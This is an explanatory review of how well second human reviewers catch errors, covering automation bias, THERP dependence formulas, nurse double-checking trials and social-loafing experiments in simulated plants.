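# Second human reviewers of AI-supported decisions when time is short

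## What is a second check, and why should it catch errors?

In a second check, another person examines a decision or action before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to correct it. Nurses do this with dangerous drugs, pilots with cockpit settings and nuclear operators with valves, and some organisations now ask for it when an AI system has recommended the decision. In *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides (2018) found that companies place a lot of confidence in two-person checks but have little evidence to justify it.

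An AI aid is a system that recommends a diagnosis or action, which a person may accept or reject. For example, an AI aid in an electricity grid's control room might recommend disconnecting a transmission line because it seems overloaded. If the operator on duty accepts, a shift supervisor then has two minutes to approve the step before the switch opens. Here, the operator on duty is the first operator, the person who makes or accepts a decision before anyone else checks it. The supervisor is the second reviewer, who checks that decision before or shortly after it takes effect. Many control rooms also have automated aids, which are older alarms and controllers that do not learn from data.

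Suppose a faulty sensor leads the aid to recommend disconnecting the line, although the line is fine and other meters on the wall show a normal load. An operator who disconnects it makes a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. The aid may also give no alert about a neighbouring line that is close to its limit. If nobody checks that line, the result is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both errors often stem from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it against other available information.

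Whether the supervisor catches the error depends partly on what they hear first. If the operator calls across the room that the line is overloaded and needs to come out, the supervisor is doing a primed check, in which the reviewer knows the expected answer before looking. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide to the vocabulary from the consultancy Human Reliability, gives the example of a hospital nurse asking a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" In an independent check, the reviewer works from the source information, here the meter readings, without knowing the first operator's result. Blinding keeps a check independent by withholding the first operator's result, or the AI's advice, until the reviewer has judged. A supervisor who can see the aid's recommendation on the screen has in effect heard the operator's decision, even if the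 operator has said nothing.

The two minutes are an example of time pressure, which is a real limit on the time available, such as a deadline or competing tasks. A red banner marked "urgent" is an urgency instruction, which means words or labels that tell a reviewer to hurry, whether or not the time available changes. A supervisor can also face time pressure without an urgency instruction.

### Four ways to arrange two people

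The phrase "second check" covers at least four arrangements, and people who use it often have different ones in mind.

In parallel monitoring, two people watch the same system at the same time, without specifically checking each other's decisions, and either can raise the alarm. If the operator and the supervisor both watch line loads all shift, an overload goes unnoticed only if both miss it.

In sequential checking, the second person examines the result after the first has finished. The supervisor's two-minute approval is one example. Another is what the nuclear industry calls independent verification, in which a second person, working at a different time and place from the first, confirms the state of a component or document (Watson and Sides take this definition from a US Department of Energy handbook). A sequential check is not always independent, though, because a supervisor who hears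 the answer before reviewing it is primed by it.

Two people can also check an action together. In concurrent verification, they stand at the same place at the same time, and each separately confirms the condition of the equipment before, during and after the action. Peer-checking is a looser version in which a colleague watches and agrees that this is the right action on the right component before anyone touches it. The colleague is not absorbed in the task and can stop the operator from using the wrong switch. The drawback is that the colleague is exposed to everything the operator is thinking.

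Finally, a second person can review a decision after it has taken effect. Watson and Sides distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one. A check that reveals an error helps only if there is time to correct it before harm follows. Reviewing the disconnection ten minutes later, for example, is useful only if operators can still reconnect the line before neighbouring lines overload.

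The way people carry out checks can also drift from the written procedure. The consultants Watson and Sides imagine two pairs of workers who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. One pair decides to do every check twice, separately and at different times, which is more independence than the procedure requires. In the other pair, one person does the checks while the other watches. Both pairs would end up with two signatures on the form. When Watson and Sides reviewed checking for a British nuclear operator, they found that staff understood the key terms very differently and that the checks were applied inconsistently across procedures.

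### The arithmetic, and what dependence does to it

The case for a second person comes from engineering, where designers install spare components so that one can fail safely. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the standard calculation in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). If each component fails 1 time in 10, two independent components in parallel both fail 1 time in 100, and three all fail 1 time in 1,000.

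If the components are people, the first operator might miss 100 of 1,000 wrong recommendations. The reviewer, who also misses 1 in 10, catches 90 of those and lets 10 through. This is a tenfold improvement for the price of one more salary, but it assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching errors that have already fooled a colleague as at catching errors in general. That assumption is open to doubt because the reviewer sees only the 100 errors that looked right to somebody competent, not a random sample of the 1,000.

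Dependence is the degree to which one person's failure makes the other person's failure more likely. The classic treatment is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written at Sandia Laboratories for the US nuclear regulator. They consider this situation, in which person A does a task and person B checks it. Squaring the error rate gives the correct chance that both fail if there is no dependence between them, but Swain and Guttmann call that "most unusual". They also think it unlikely that B would miss everything A missed. The level of dependence is usually somewhere between these extremes, and since data on checkers were scarce, they divided the range into five levels and gave each a formula.

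*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the five formulas from the final edition (1983) of the handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The formulas take N, the probability that the reviewer would miss the error when working alone, and give the probability that the reviewer misses it after the first operator has missed it. Multiplying that result by the first operator's miss rate gives the share of errors that get past both. The table assumes that the two people are equally good at catching errors.

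| Dependence | Reviewer's miss rate after a first failure | Same, if N = 0.1 | Both miss, if N = 0.1 | Both miss, if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Yang and Park point out that all five have the form a + (1 − a)N, where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. At high dependence a is 1/2, so the reviewer behaves like a copy of the first operator half the time and like someone working alone the other half, and the tenfold improvement shrinks to less than twofold.

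The last column is relevant to control rooms because they employ skilled people. When each person misses 1 in 10 errors, low dependence makes joint failures about one and a half times as common as they would be if the two people's misses were independent. When each misses only 1 in 100, low dependence makes joint failures about six times as common, and high dependence makes them fifty times as common. Once the first person has missed an error, the reviewer's miss rate never drops below 5% at low dependence or 50% at high dependence, however skilled the reviewer is. An organisation that has already trained its staff well therefore has more to gain from separating the two people than from asking both to be more careful.

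Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, apply the method to a reactor with a small coolant leak. One operator works the control panels while a second senior operator is on the telephone, talking a junior colleague through valve changes elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain assign high dependence because they expect the operator on the phone to mostly trust the one at the panels, and they judge that he will catch about half of that operator's errors. One possible error is misreading a pressure chart. They put its probability at 0.006 under normal conditions and multiply by five for the stress of an emergency, which gives 0.03. The second operator lowers this to about 0.015, which is still higher than the 0.006 for one operator under normal conditions. If the two operators' errors were independent, the probability would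 be 0.03 squared, or 0.0009, which is about one seventeenth of 0.015.

Analysts choose the level of dependence mostly by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise that dependence rises as two tasks come closer in time and space, as their functions become more closely related, and as the people doing them become more alike in status, training and responsibility. By that guidance, two operators with the same training who sit side by side and decide within two minutes of each other are unlikely to be independent. Swain and Guttmann also tell analysts to be suspicious of any extremely low joint failure rate calculated for one person checking another.

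Their best illustration is a tax return. If a taxpayer gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses, the accountant cannot detect it, and dependence is complete. If someone adds up a column of figures twice in the same way, dependence is high. Adding upwards the second time lowers it, but a badly written 3 can look like an 8 from either direction. Waiting a day and redoing the work makes the arithmetic practically independent, but a misreading of an ambiguous instruction will probably recur. So a delay or a change of method protects against slips much better than against misunderstandings. A supervisor who recalculates the load on the line will catch a mistyped number, but cannot detect a believable false reading if the supervisor and the aid both rely on the same faulty sensor.

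The formulas look more exact than they are. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The handbook recommended revising them when data arrived, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. In their draft, Swain and Guttmann made "no apology" for relying heavily on their own judgement.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the weight a rather than rely on judgement, estimating it for eight pairs of actions from the error records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates ran from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's "moderate" level. This is weak evidence about reviewers, mainly because the same student performed both actions in each pair, so the data concern one person's successive slips. Each estimate also rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures, and every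 pair they list had at least one, which pushes the numbers up. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model of how a first failure changes the context in which people take later actions. The old formulas are best used here to show how quickly the benefit of a second person shrinks, not to predict what will happen in any particular control room.

### Can adding people make things worse?

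In the handbook's model, adding a second person never does harm. The pair does as well as the first operator alone at complete dependence, and better at every other level of dependence. But the model assumes that each person's own ability stays fixed, which is open to challenge because people who know about each other may change how they work.

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. Cymek and colleagues explain that checking an automated system invites social loafing because one diligent person is usually enough, so each of two people can reasonably suspect that their own effort will make no difference. They also observed the effect among students who believed that a partner was monitoring the same process. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that, because of social loafing, adding people might make a hazardous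 facility less safe. Cymek and colleagues report his calculation that if each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three are still more reliable than a lone operator. In larger crews, overall reliability declines and eventually falls below that of one person.

Suppose, for example, that a lone operator catches 90% of errors, and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people who each catch 75% will together catch about 94%, if their misses are otherwise independent. Three at 60% also catch about 94%, four at 45% catch 91%, and five at 30% catch 83%, which is worse than one person alone. The result depends on how the loss is calculated. If each extra person instead lowers everyone's current rate by 15%, the crew does worse than the lone operator only when it reaches eleven people.

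With a single second reviewer, then, loafing of this size does not by itself cancel the benefit. If the two people's errors are independent, each person's catch rate would have to fall from 90% to about 68% before the pair did no better than one person alone. But loafing and dependence together can make the pair do worse. If the two people who each catch 75% of errors are highly dependent, the handbook's formula implies that the first misses 25% of errors and the reviewer misses 62.5% of those. About 16% then get past both, compared with 10% for the lone operator. Nobody has measured this combination in a real control room, and the example shows only that it is possible. Still, it requires only a modest drop in effort and two colleagues who tend to see things the same way, and neither is unusual.

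### Three reasons a reviewer fails

The arithmetic combines every kind of failure into one number, but a supervisor may approve the wrong disconnection for quite different reasons.

A second check can fail because the checker doesn't really look. Human Reliability, whose author once did fieldwork on hospital wards, describes what some nurses called the goldfish check. A colleague holds up a bag of clear fluid from across the room, and at that distance the checker can confirm only that there are no goldfish in it. Watson and Sides report similar habits from their nuclear client, where two-person checks had become superficial and staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors. Perceived time pressure could lead people to skip a check altogether. Social loafing is mostly a failure of this kind.

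A reviewer may also look at the evidence and miss the error. The supervisor skims the meter readings and sees what the operator said would be there. Watson and Sides call this a known weakness of second-person checks, because when the first person passes on information before the check, the second forms a false expectation and interprets the evidence in light of it. Sometimes the reviewer misses the error without any false expectation, because the display is confusing or two minutes is too short to work through the problem.

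A reviewer may also see the error, or something that looks wrong, and give way. Deference means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own, even after looking at the evidence. Rank is the familiar cause, and Watson and Sides found that people checking the work of someone senior to them may not raise their concerns. A reviewer can also defer to an AI aid, believing that its output probably reflects something the reviewer has not considered.

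These failures look identical from the outside, since each ends with the reviewer signing a wrong decision. Telling them apart requires a record of which readings the reviewer opened and what they thought before learning anyone else's view. Extra time may help a supervisor who was looking in the right place but had not finished, but it will do little for one who had already noticed the normal meter readings and decided not to contradict the operator.

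## Do two nurses catch more medication errors than one?

In the best-studied form of second human check, which involves no AI, one nurse prepares a drug and another confirms it before the patient receives it. According to Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, American hospitals took the idea from engineering in the 1960s, and it spread around the world before anyone had tested whether it reduced errors on wards. Johanna Westbrook, who heads a health-systems research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, led two of the main studies of the practice and co-wrote its best-known review. She now argues that hospitals should stop making it compulsory.

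### The 2026 trial and its puzzling 10%

In a trial run by Westbrook's team, pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than nurses working alone, although Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the errors when working in pairs.

The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. The nurses gave some sets of medicines with one nurse checking alone, and others with both nurses independently checking the drug, the dose and the other details. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

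Single checks detected 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks detected 77.7%, a gain of about 11 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. After statistical adjustment, the relative gain was 11% (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), so the benefit is probably real but could be very small.

The 10% therefore cannot describe whole pairs. It fits a comparison the team made to look for social loafing, between how many errors nurses caught when checking alone and how many they caught when checking first in a pair. Nurses who knew that a colleague would check next caught fewer errors, but the colleague then caught enough of the rest for the pair to catch more than a nurse checking alone. Westbrook does not state whether the 10% is relative or absolute. A relative fall would lower the average nurse's detection rate from about 66% to 60%, and an absolute fall would lower it to 56%. The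 relative reading seems more likely, because the team expressed its main comparisons as ratios.

The pairs still did much worse than a simple calculation would suggest. If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors and their misses were unrelated, only 11.4% would get past both, and the pair would catch 88.6%. If loafing cut both nurses' detection by a tenth, to about 60%, and their misses were still unrelated, the pair would catch about 84%. On these assumptions, loafing explains roughly 5 points of the 11-point shortfall, and the other 6 come from errors that both nurses tended to miss. The split is rough because the team measured loafing only in the nurse who went first. The shared misses also don't necessarily mean that one nurse influenced the other, since some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

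Only the experienced nurses benefited from double checks. Those with five or more years of clinical work caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with independent double checks. Nurses with less than five years caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, and the adjusted estimate of the effect for them ranged from 14% worse to 11% better. These early-career nurses also loafed more, detecting 26% more errors alone than when they went first in a pair. If that figure is relative, a nurse who catches 73% of errors alone catches about 58% when a colleague is due to check afterwards. One possible reason is that junior nurses expect the colleague to know better. However, these figures are less certain than the overall result because the 82 nurses were split into two groups, and it is odd that experienced nurses did worse than juniors when working alone.

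Independent checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly thought it was unworkable on a busy ward.

### Why an earlier trial found a larger benefit

Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses on a simulated adult patient with sepsis. They randomised some pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and the others to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. They planted two errors: a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

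| Trial and group or error | Detected with single check | Detected with double check |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| 2026 trial, five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

Pairs did better overall in both trials, so the trials conflict only if the 10% is mistaken for a result about pairs. The size of the benefit differs a good deal, though, probably in part because of the type of error. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Spotting the wrong vial is a check in this sense, but recognising that a prescribed dose is wrong for the patient's weight requires critical thinking, because the label and the prescription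 can match and both be wrong. Every double-checking pair caught the wrong vial, but two thirds missed the wrong dose. A second person seems to help most reliably when comparing the right two sources is enough to reveal the error.

The tasks differed too. Douglass and colleagues tested one drug in one emergency, while the nurses in the 2026 trial worked through about 28 doses in each two-hour session. Over that many doses, nurses' attention can fade, and each nurse can learn how much to rely on the other.

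The 2026 trial also had the same nurses use both methods, whereas Douglass and colleagues compared pairs giving different drugs. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous, so they may have taken more care with it whatever the policy said, which would exaggerate the benefit of double-checking. But 4 of the 22 single-check pairs chose to double-check anyway, which would make the benefit look smaller. In some double-checking pairs, the second nurse made an error more likely to get through by wrongly reassuring a colleague who had noticed a problem or by rushing the colleague through the procedure.

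Chance could account for much of the remaining difference. With a double check, 7 of 21 pairs detected the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 without one. The odds of detection were five times as high with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 27.7 times. For the wrong vial, the interval runs from 1.0 to 408.5. The 2026 trial better shows how much an independent check helps on average, while the earlier trial is more useful for seeing which errors a second person tends to miss.

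### What double checks look like on a ward

Nurses in the 2026 trial checked independently because the researchers had set the task up that way, but nurses on real wards almost never do. In 2016 Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Trained observers recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know what kind of check was used then compared each dose with the patient's chart to find errors.

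Hospital policy called for an independent double check on 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do it. Nurses did an independent check on 36 of these doses (1.0%), a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none on the other 231 (6.5%). The team counted a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at even one step, so some primed checks may have been mostly independent. Even by a looser standard, though, practice differed greatly from the written procedure.

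The primed checks made no detectable difference to errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the team counted any departure, other than in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A moderate benefit is still possible, particularly since so few doses went without a full check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work on wards.

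Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. Double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent, so priming does not always make a check useless. Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, and a nurse who is unsure about a dose can ask a colleague to look at a specific problem. The reduction was mainly in dose errors, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing another task at the same time, and those nurses might have made fewer errors anyway.

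Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the team estimated that checking used 133 nurse-hours a day (almost 17 eight-hour shifts) and cost A$2.7 million a year. The estimate excludes time spent looking for a second nurse. In her 2026 article, Westbrook gives higher figures of about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year for a children's hospital with more than 3,000 doses a day. She cites the same study, but its published estimates are the lower ones.

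### What the wider research adds

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study published up to October 2018 that measured whether nurses double-checked or whether this reduced errors. They found 13 and rated only three as good. One of the three recorded only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. Another was the trial by Douglass and colleagues, which the reviewers counted as showing no significant association between double-checking and errors. The third, from a Finnish hospital, covered 1,058 doses given to 122 patients, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. The Finnish study was not randomised, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

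None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors, which is a weaker claim than saying it does not work.

The older randomised trials found fewer errors with double-checking, but both had weaknesses in how they counted errors. In a 1992 trial on three Australian geriatric wards, covering 129,234 doses, there were 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors. In a US trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double-checking appeared to reduce errors, but the effect was no longer significant after the analysts accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. The nurses in the double-checking group also reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers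 found the other group's errors by reading patients' records. Self-reports usually miss more errors, which biased the comparison in favour of double-checking.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, objected to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019), arguing that all seven studies that tested for an effect showed fewer errors with double-checking. ISMP also counts the trial by Douglass and colleagues as a positive result, at least for the wrong vial, which is a fair reading of a result on the edge of statistical significance. The claim about all seven studies is harder to defend. In one of them, set in 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 recorded errors reached patients despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 when one nurse checked. These numbers are too small to show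 that double-checking did harm, but they do not show that it helped.

### How a check turns into a signature

Hospital policies often allow weak checks. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals. Of these policies, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and only 4% said staff always followed the policy. One officer thought nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when "what is this?" would be safer.

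Even when the policy is clear, other work can keep nurses from double-checking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double checks and what makes them do more. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Nurses also skipped checks deliberately when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

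In *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 nurses in a Hong Kong emergency department that sees more than 400 patients a day. The department uses designated checkers, who are senior nurses with special training, for its most dangerous drugs. Most interviewees said distraction was the main obstacle, and one checker described interruptions from patients, families and colleagues during the check. More than half worried that there were too few designated checkers at night. Patients also moved around the department, so a nurse might have to search the X-ray rooms before anyone could confirm that the drug was going to the right person.

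Under these conditions, telling the second nurse the answer is an obvious way to save time. The nurse can then glance at the syringe and return to an interrupted task without finding the prescription or working out the dose. A signature doesn't show whether the check was independent, and Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers often measure only whether staff documented a second check. Some hospitals improved compliance by using reminders, training or barcode-supported audits, but having more signed checks does not necessarily mean the checks are better.

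Nurses also often skip the parts of a double-check that take the most thought. Koyama and colleagues report that in a British children's hospital, where observers watched 2,000 doses, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. This is worrying because dose errors were the ones that most pairs missed in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, even though those pairs double-checked.

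Nurses may not notice how much haste affects their checks. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018). About 87% were sure that they checked well despite pressure and interruptions, although 28% agreed that double-checking was often a superficial routine. While 30% thought that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, only 15% said this of themselves. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure performance, but the answers suggest that asking staff is a poor way to find out whether their checks still work.

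A heavy workload does not always make checks less accurate. In *Independent Double Checks* (2019), ISMP cites an experiment in which pharmacy staff caught 95% of planted errors regardless of their workload or how long they had been on shift. Pharmacy staff may handle a heavy workload better than ward nurses because checking is a regular part of their job, whereas a nurse often has to leave another patient to do it.

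### Should hospitals keep double checks or drop them?

ISMP wants hospitals to keep independent checks for a few dangerous drugs and tasks. It says these checks can detect up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. But the 95% comes from studies of drug dispensing and pharmacy orders, and in the trials, nurses giving medicines caught a much smaller share of errors overall. ISMP argues more convincingly that second checks should target the errors people are well placed to catch. A barcode scanner is better than a person at confirming the drug, the dose and the patient, but a second nurse at the bedside may be the best way to catch a wrongly programmed infusion pump. ISMP also accepts that a second person will often miss errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label.

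Double checks have uses besides catching mistakes. All 82 English policies required them for some or all controlled drugs, partly to prevent theft, and a witness can deter theft without catching any dosing errors. In the Swiss survey, 95% of nurses found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance may make the job more bearable, but it could also lead a nurse to take less care.

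The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) describes a hospital team that suspected double-checking made care less safe because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The 2026 trial supports the team's point about effort, but pairs still caught more errors overall. The time that compulsory double-checks take is a stronger argument for dropping them. Westbrook argues that they take nurses away from deteriorating patients and delay urgent medicines such as antibiotics, while the primed checks nurses do in practice bring no clear benefit.

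*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines a US hospital unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is the most direct evidence that a hospital can remove the requirement without obvious harm, but a single unit could go 40 months without the kind of rare, catastrophic error that worries ISMP.

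*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of Italian units, offers weak evidence for double-checking every drug. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Yet units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. If double-checking explained the difference, the units without it should have reported the most errors. Differences in how willingly staff report errors could easily produce this pattern.

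ISMP and Westbrook disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want fewer double checks, and they differ mainly on who should decide when one is necessary. ISMP wants hospitals to choose a short list of drugs and tasks that require one, while Westbrook would leave more to the nurse's judgement. The Sydney study partly supports Westbrook, since nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check. But the least experienced nurses there were the most likely to ask for a check, while the nurses who gained from an independent check in the 2026 trial were the experienced ones. If hospitals leave the decision entirely to individuals, the nurses who would benefit most may be the least likely to ask. Compulsory checks for a short list of the most dangerous drugs, with voluntary checks elsewhere, fit the evidence better than universal checking or none.

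The NHS is preparing to test a reduction in double-checking. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month study in six clinical services across three hospital trusts, excluding cancer services that already have their own checking rules. A safe single check will become the default, and the electronic prescribing system will stop requiring a second signature for drugs that previously needed one. Newly qualified, temporary and agency nurses will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the drug alone but briefly asks a colleague about a particular difficulty, such as a complex calculation. This resembles the voluntary checks in Sydney, and it leaves one person clearly responsible for the dose.

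Researchers will observe nurses before and after the change and survey them about care they had no time to give. The study has no randomised comparison group because it is meant to test whether wards can make the change and whether the measurements work. Fylan and colleagues intend to test safety in a later randomised trial.

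## Do second reviewers slacken or defer when someone else has already checked?

In the 2026 nurse trial, nurses who knew that a colleague would check after them caught fewer errors. Detection rates alone cannot show whether they looked at less of the evidence or looked at all of it less carefully. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied this with a simulated chemical plant, in which a computer logs every reading a participant opens.

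### Two people watching the same automated process

Cymek and colleagues gave each participant three tasks to do at once. In the mental arithmetic task, the screen showed the actual and required amounts of a chemical for ten seconds, and the participant had to type in the difference to order more. In another task, the participant had to replace the fluid in two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in a fixed order.

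The remaining task was to monitor an automated aid that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each one, it displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening two readings, and could take manual control if the readings contradicted it. They had five seconds to open a reading before the chamber disappeared and another soon replaced it. Each reading they opened gave them three more seconds. The researchers counted a chamber as fully checked only if someone had opened both readings.

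The researchers randomly assigned 36 people, all but one of them students, to monitor the aid alone or with a partner. Partners sat next to each other, separated by a wall, and were told not to talk. They shared only the monitoring task. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would count, so a fault found by either partner would count for both. This is parallel monitoring rather than a second review, because neither partner could see what the other had checked.

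Each participant worked through 144 chambers in about 48 minutes.

| Who was monitoring | Chambers fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person who believed a partner was also monitoring | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners together | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | about 137 | 95% |

The last row estimates how many chambers two people could have checked without loafing. A person alone skipped 22% of the chambers, so two such people would both skip about 5% if their skips were unrelated. This calculation gives everyone the average rate, but individual differences matter with so few pairs, since one person who checks everything brings the pair to 144 whatever the partner does. Partners might also skip the same chambers, for instance when a diagnosis appears at an awkward point in the other tasks. As a rough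 guide, the estimate suggests that a second person should have added about 25 checked chambers, but the real pairs added only 13.

That gain of 13 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person, but their experiment was too small to show that. Pairs left an average of 19 chambers unchecked, compared with about 32 for one person, and a real reduction of that size would be worth having. The published statistics also imply more team scores than there were teams, so the analysis probably counted each pair twice, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The drop in individual effort, from 112 to 85, is better supported (p = 0.03), and two earlier Berlin experiments found the same effect.

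The loss grew as the session went on. People working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked slightly less, so pairs had a clear lead in the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks but only a very small one afterwards. It is unclear whether the decline would continue over a full shift.

People with partners were less likely to feel solely responsible for monitoring, but they rated their motivation and performance about the same as people working alone did. Cymek and colleagues did not report results for the other two tasks, so participants could have moved their effort to those tasks, which nobody else was covering. Doing so would be sensible for a busy operator, but it would still leave the automated aid with less supervision than two people would be expected to provide.

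The aid in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the results show how often people checked but not how many failures they would catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures and added a third group. Some participants with partners expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback after the experiment. Those who expected only a team evaluation checked less often than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures, and their teams did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

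Loafing removes more of the benefit of a partner when people already do well alone. If partners' misses are independent, a 25% loss in each partner's detection rate roughly cancels that benefit for an operator who would catch 90% of failures alone. For an operator who would catch 80% alone, the same loss leaves each partner at 60% and the pair at 84%, which is a small gain.

The recovery in the feedback group is good evidence that the problem was motivation. Participants could check more, and did when they expected someone to look at their individual results. They were due to receive the feedback only at the end, so expecting it was enough. This may be harder to copy in a real control room, because managers rarely know which readings each person opened, and a reliable aid fails too seldom for anyone to be scored fairly.

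The partners in the 2016 experiment could not talk to each other, which may also have contributed. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) had 16 students proofread a text alone, while 16 pairs each shared a booklet and discussed the errors they found. On average, the pairs found 9.94 of 20 planted misprints and the individuals found 6.31. Nihei and colleagues argue that two people who discuss errors do better than two who work separately, because each learns from the other what kinds of error to look for.

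Their figures support this for only half of the misprints. If two people read separately and each found errors at the rate individuals did, together they would find about 4.3 of the 10 misspelled or garbled words. The pairs who discussed the text found 5.6. For the 10 words that were wrong only in context, the same estimate is about 6.3, and the pairs found 4.4. Overall, the pairs did no better than the estimate, and each pair used three times as much working time as one individual. Discussion may help people notice surface errors but make it harder to follow the meaning.

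### Checking after someone who is nearly always right

In *Sequential human redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people inspect the quality of chemical products one after the other. Reviewers who could see the first checker's results learned that this person made almost no errors. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Reviewers who could not see those results did not reduce their effort.

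Even so, the unblinded pairs did better than a single checker, unlike the pairs in the parallel experiments. This is probably because a second reviewer only has to add to a nearly complete check. If the first checker finds 95 of 100 defects and the reviewer inspects only half the products, the reviewer can still expect to find two or three of the remaining five. In parallel monitoring, both people cut back on the same task at the same time, so there may be no thorough check for the second person to add to.

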